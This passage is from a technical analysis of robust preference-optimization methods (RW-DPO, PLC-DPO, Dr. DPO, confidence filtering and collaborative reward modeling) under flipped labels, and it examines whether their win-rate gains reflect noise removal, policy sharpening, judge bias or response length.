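A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 ignores the comparison, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for the language model, the weight can't fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label and almost ignored the labels that the policy contradicted most.

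Neither method seems to find enough flipped labels to explain its win rate. When 30% of labels were flipped, discarding every label RW-DPO flagged would have lowered that share only to about 26%. Judging by its results at 20% and 30%, plain DPO would win around 38% of the time at that flip rate, but RW-DPO won 55.1%.

PLC-DPO did worse at finding flipped labels. When Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the final policies, the comparisons it corrected were no more likely to be flipped than comparisons chosen at random. The policies may have memorized their labels by then, but a policy that had successfully reversed the flipped labels should still disagree with them at the end of training.

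*PLC-DPO* reports better detection with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight for the flipped state was 0.47 on flipped comparisons and 0.20 on the rest. But in a test that flipped 5% of labels, targeting hard comparisons, PLC-DPO classified 26% of all labels as more likely flipped than correct or tied, and it assigned higher reliability to the flipped labels than to the others.

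### Less noise, or a policy that moves further?

Both methods also beat plain DPO without any flipped labels, by 11 points after one pass and by 3 to 4 points after two. They may be correcting errors in the original data, or they may be sharpening the policy, moving it further towards the responses it already favours. Luo and colleagues observe that reducing the weight of contradicted comparisons makes the remaining margins grow.

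The one-pass results allow a rough test. With clean labels, one pass of either method reaches a win rate that plain DPO would reach after about 1.9 passes. The previous estimate for plain DPO counts a pass with flip rate ε as 1 − 2ε clean passes. Suppose that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO remove no noise and simply multiply this number by 1.9. Interpolating between the DPO results then predicts:

| Flip rate | Predicted win rate | PLC-DPO, one pass | RW-DPO, one pass |
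|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| 30% | 33% | 32.6% | 31.6% |

The prediction is close in every case. After one pass, the methods' advantage over DPO also shrinks as labels get noisier, from 11 points with no flipped labels to 5 or 6 points with 30% flipped. If the methods worked by removing noise, their advantage should grow as noise increases.

A constant speed-up doesn't explain the results after the second pass. At 30% flips, it would give a win rate of about 45%, ten points below what the methods achieved. The policy's larger margins may make flips easier to find by then. Depending on the flip rate, 17% to 42% of RW-DPO's flags were real flips after one pass, rising to 24% to 50% after two, though the one-pass runs also used a lower threshold for flagging. The methods may also sharpen the policy more strongly as training continues. KL measurements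 could help settle this, but Luo and colleagues report none.

If sharpening is the main reason, the results still support the view that noisy labels limit the performance of DPO policies, but they don't show that the repairs removed the noise.

Other results from *PLC-DPO* show that rescaling margins is not enough. In tests on the original UltraFeedback labels, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO on average, compared with 51.2% for a version that only rescaled margins and 51.6% for a version without label reversal. Most of the gain therefore came from reversing labels, even though the tests added no label flips.

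### Judge and response length

Both papers use the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, and it disagrees with the UltraFeedback labels on 22.9% of held-out comparisons. PLC-DPO tends to put more weight on the flipped state for these comparisons. *PLC-DPO* presents this as agreement with an independent reward model, but cites the same Skywork work for both that model and the judge. Reversing such labels would raise the win rate and lower accuracy, as happened here. The higher win rate could reflect a real improvement if the labels are wrong, or a bias that the policy and judge share.

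A different judge found a smaller advantage. The experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare PLC-DPO with plain DPO, using 7-billion-parameter policies trained on unflipped labels:

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Vicuna | 76.9% | 61.3% |

Claude judged only 200 responses from AlpacaEval 2 and 80 from Vicuna, so each win rate from its judgments is about two standard errors above 50%. PLC-DPO probably does beat DPO, but by less than the main results suggest. No second judge compared the policies trained on flipped labels.

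Response length may also contribute to the high win rates, since judges often prefer longer answers and preference training often makes answers longer. Luo and colleagues report ordinary win rates, not corrected for length. *PLC-DPO* mentions length-controlled win rates in its evaluation protocol but reports none in its results tables. It also includes a baseline called rDPO, for which it cites a paper on separating length from quality. That baseline may not be the noise-corrected loss described above, so its results are poor evidence about that loss.

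### Dr. DPO's higher win rate with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested repairs with a different model, dataset and judge. Their own method, Dr. DPO, minimizes

−β′ · log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ controls how strongly it distrusts contradicted labels. At the default β′ = 1, the push on a comparison is proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m). This is largest at a margin of zero and falls off on both sides. When the policy contradicts a label by a margin of 3, plain DPO pushes about twice as hard as at zero, while Dr. DPO pushes less than a fifth as hard.

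| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The results for cDPO and rDPO resemble those of Luo and colleagues. cDPO has almost the same accuracy as DPO but a lower win rate. rDPO recovers 4.5 of the 5.4 points that DPO lost to flips. Without flips, rDPO does worse than DPO, so its gain looks like a correction for noise rather than a general improvement. The evidence is thin, because it is a single set of results with no spread across training runs.

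Dr. DPO's win rate is five points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. (The paper's text attributes the 56.7% win rate to plain DPO, but two of its tables list it under Dr. DPO.) Removing noise can at best restore the unflipped result, so something else must have raised the win rate above it. It could have been chance, particularly if the test used only a few hundred prompts, or the flips might have slowed a policy that would otherwise have moved too far. Either way, the 12.7-point advantage over DPO at 40% flips overstates how much harm from noise Dr. DPO repaired.

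### Filtering out close pairs

Gao and colleagues tried removing unreliable comparisons before training. They gave each comparison a confidence of σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in gold reward between the better and the worse response, and kept only those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 kept pairs with Δ of at least 1.4 and removed more than half of the data.

This filter consistently raised win rates under both the simulated stochastic and Gaussian noise, where errors fell mostly on close pairs. It didn't help with uniform flips, which affect all pairs equally, because filtering left the noise rate unchanged. Very high thresholds, such as 0.99, lowered win rates because too little data remained.

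The filter removed the same close pairs under uniform flips but did not improve win rate, so training on clearer comparisons can't be the whole reason for the gain. Win rate improved only when the remaining labels were also more accurate. If close pairs with flipped labels did most of the harm under uniform noise, removing them should have helped too, unless the lost data cancelled the benefit.

Developers couldn't use this filter as it stands, because it requires the gold reward that defines the correct labels and later judges the policy. The filter must also have ignored which response each label favoured, since otherwise it could have used the gold reward to identify every random flip. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating confidence in other ways, for example with several reward models, but they tested only the gold reward.

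### Repairs for the reward model

If optimization compounds reward errors, a more reliable reward model should restore much of the win rate that PPO loses when labels are flipped. Zhang and colleagues designed collaborative reward modeling (CRM) to make the reward model more reliable. CRM trains two reward models side by side, and each selects the lowest-loss comparisons in a batch for the other to learn from. It discards 20% of each batch, or 30% when 40% of the labels are flipped. It also orders the training data from large reward margins to small ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

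CRM improved reward accuracy, though not only under noise. For models trained on HH-RLHF, these are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Flip rate | Standard reward model | CRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 77.6% | 11.1 |
| 20% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 10.4 |
| 40% | 64.4% | 74.4% | 9.9 |

The gain is slightly larger without flips. CRM may be removing errors from the original labels, or filtering and reordering may help for other reasons. For the models trained on Skywork-Reward, a cleaner dataset, however, the gain grew with noise, from 2.3 points without flips to 8.8 points at 40% flips.

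One result suggests that a reward model can compound its own errors when it filters its training data. With 40% of preference labels flipped, a single reward model that did this scored 67.6% on RewardBench, compared with 74.4% for CRM. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps the comparisons that agree with its existing errors. This feedback occurs before any policy training, so it isn't evidence that PPO amplifies errors.

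Zhang and colleagues also applied CRM's filtering to DPO. The filtered version beat plain DPO trained at the same flip rate, and its advantage grew with the noise. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its win rate against plain DPO, with ties counted as half, was 53% with no flips, 58.5% at a 20% flip rate and 68.5% at 40%. Because both policies in each comparison were trained at the same flip rate, these win rates don't measure how close CRM came to the clean-label result.

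The evidence for PPO is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that policies trained against CRM reward models gave better responses in dialogue and summarization, but they discuss this comparison in terms of the natural noise in HH-RLHF and don't describe any injected flips. The evidence for reward-model ensembles has a similar gap. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles raised gold reward more with flipped labels than with clean ones, which fits compounding, but we can't tell from a gain in gold reward how much of a lost win rate ensembles would restore.

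Zhang and colleagues could run the missing test by training a CRM reward model and an ensemble on the flipped labels from their PPO simulation, then measuring how much of the 25.6-point loss in win rate each one recovers.
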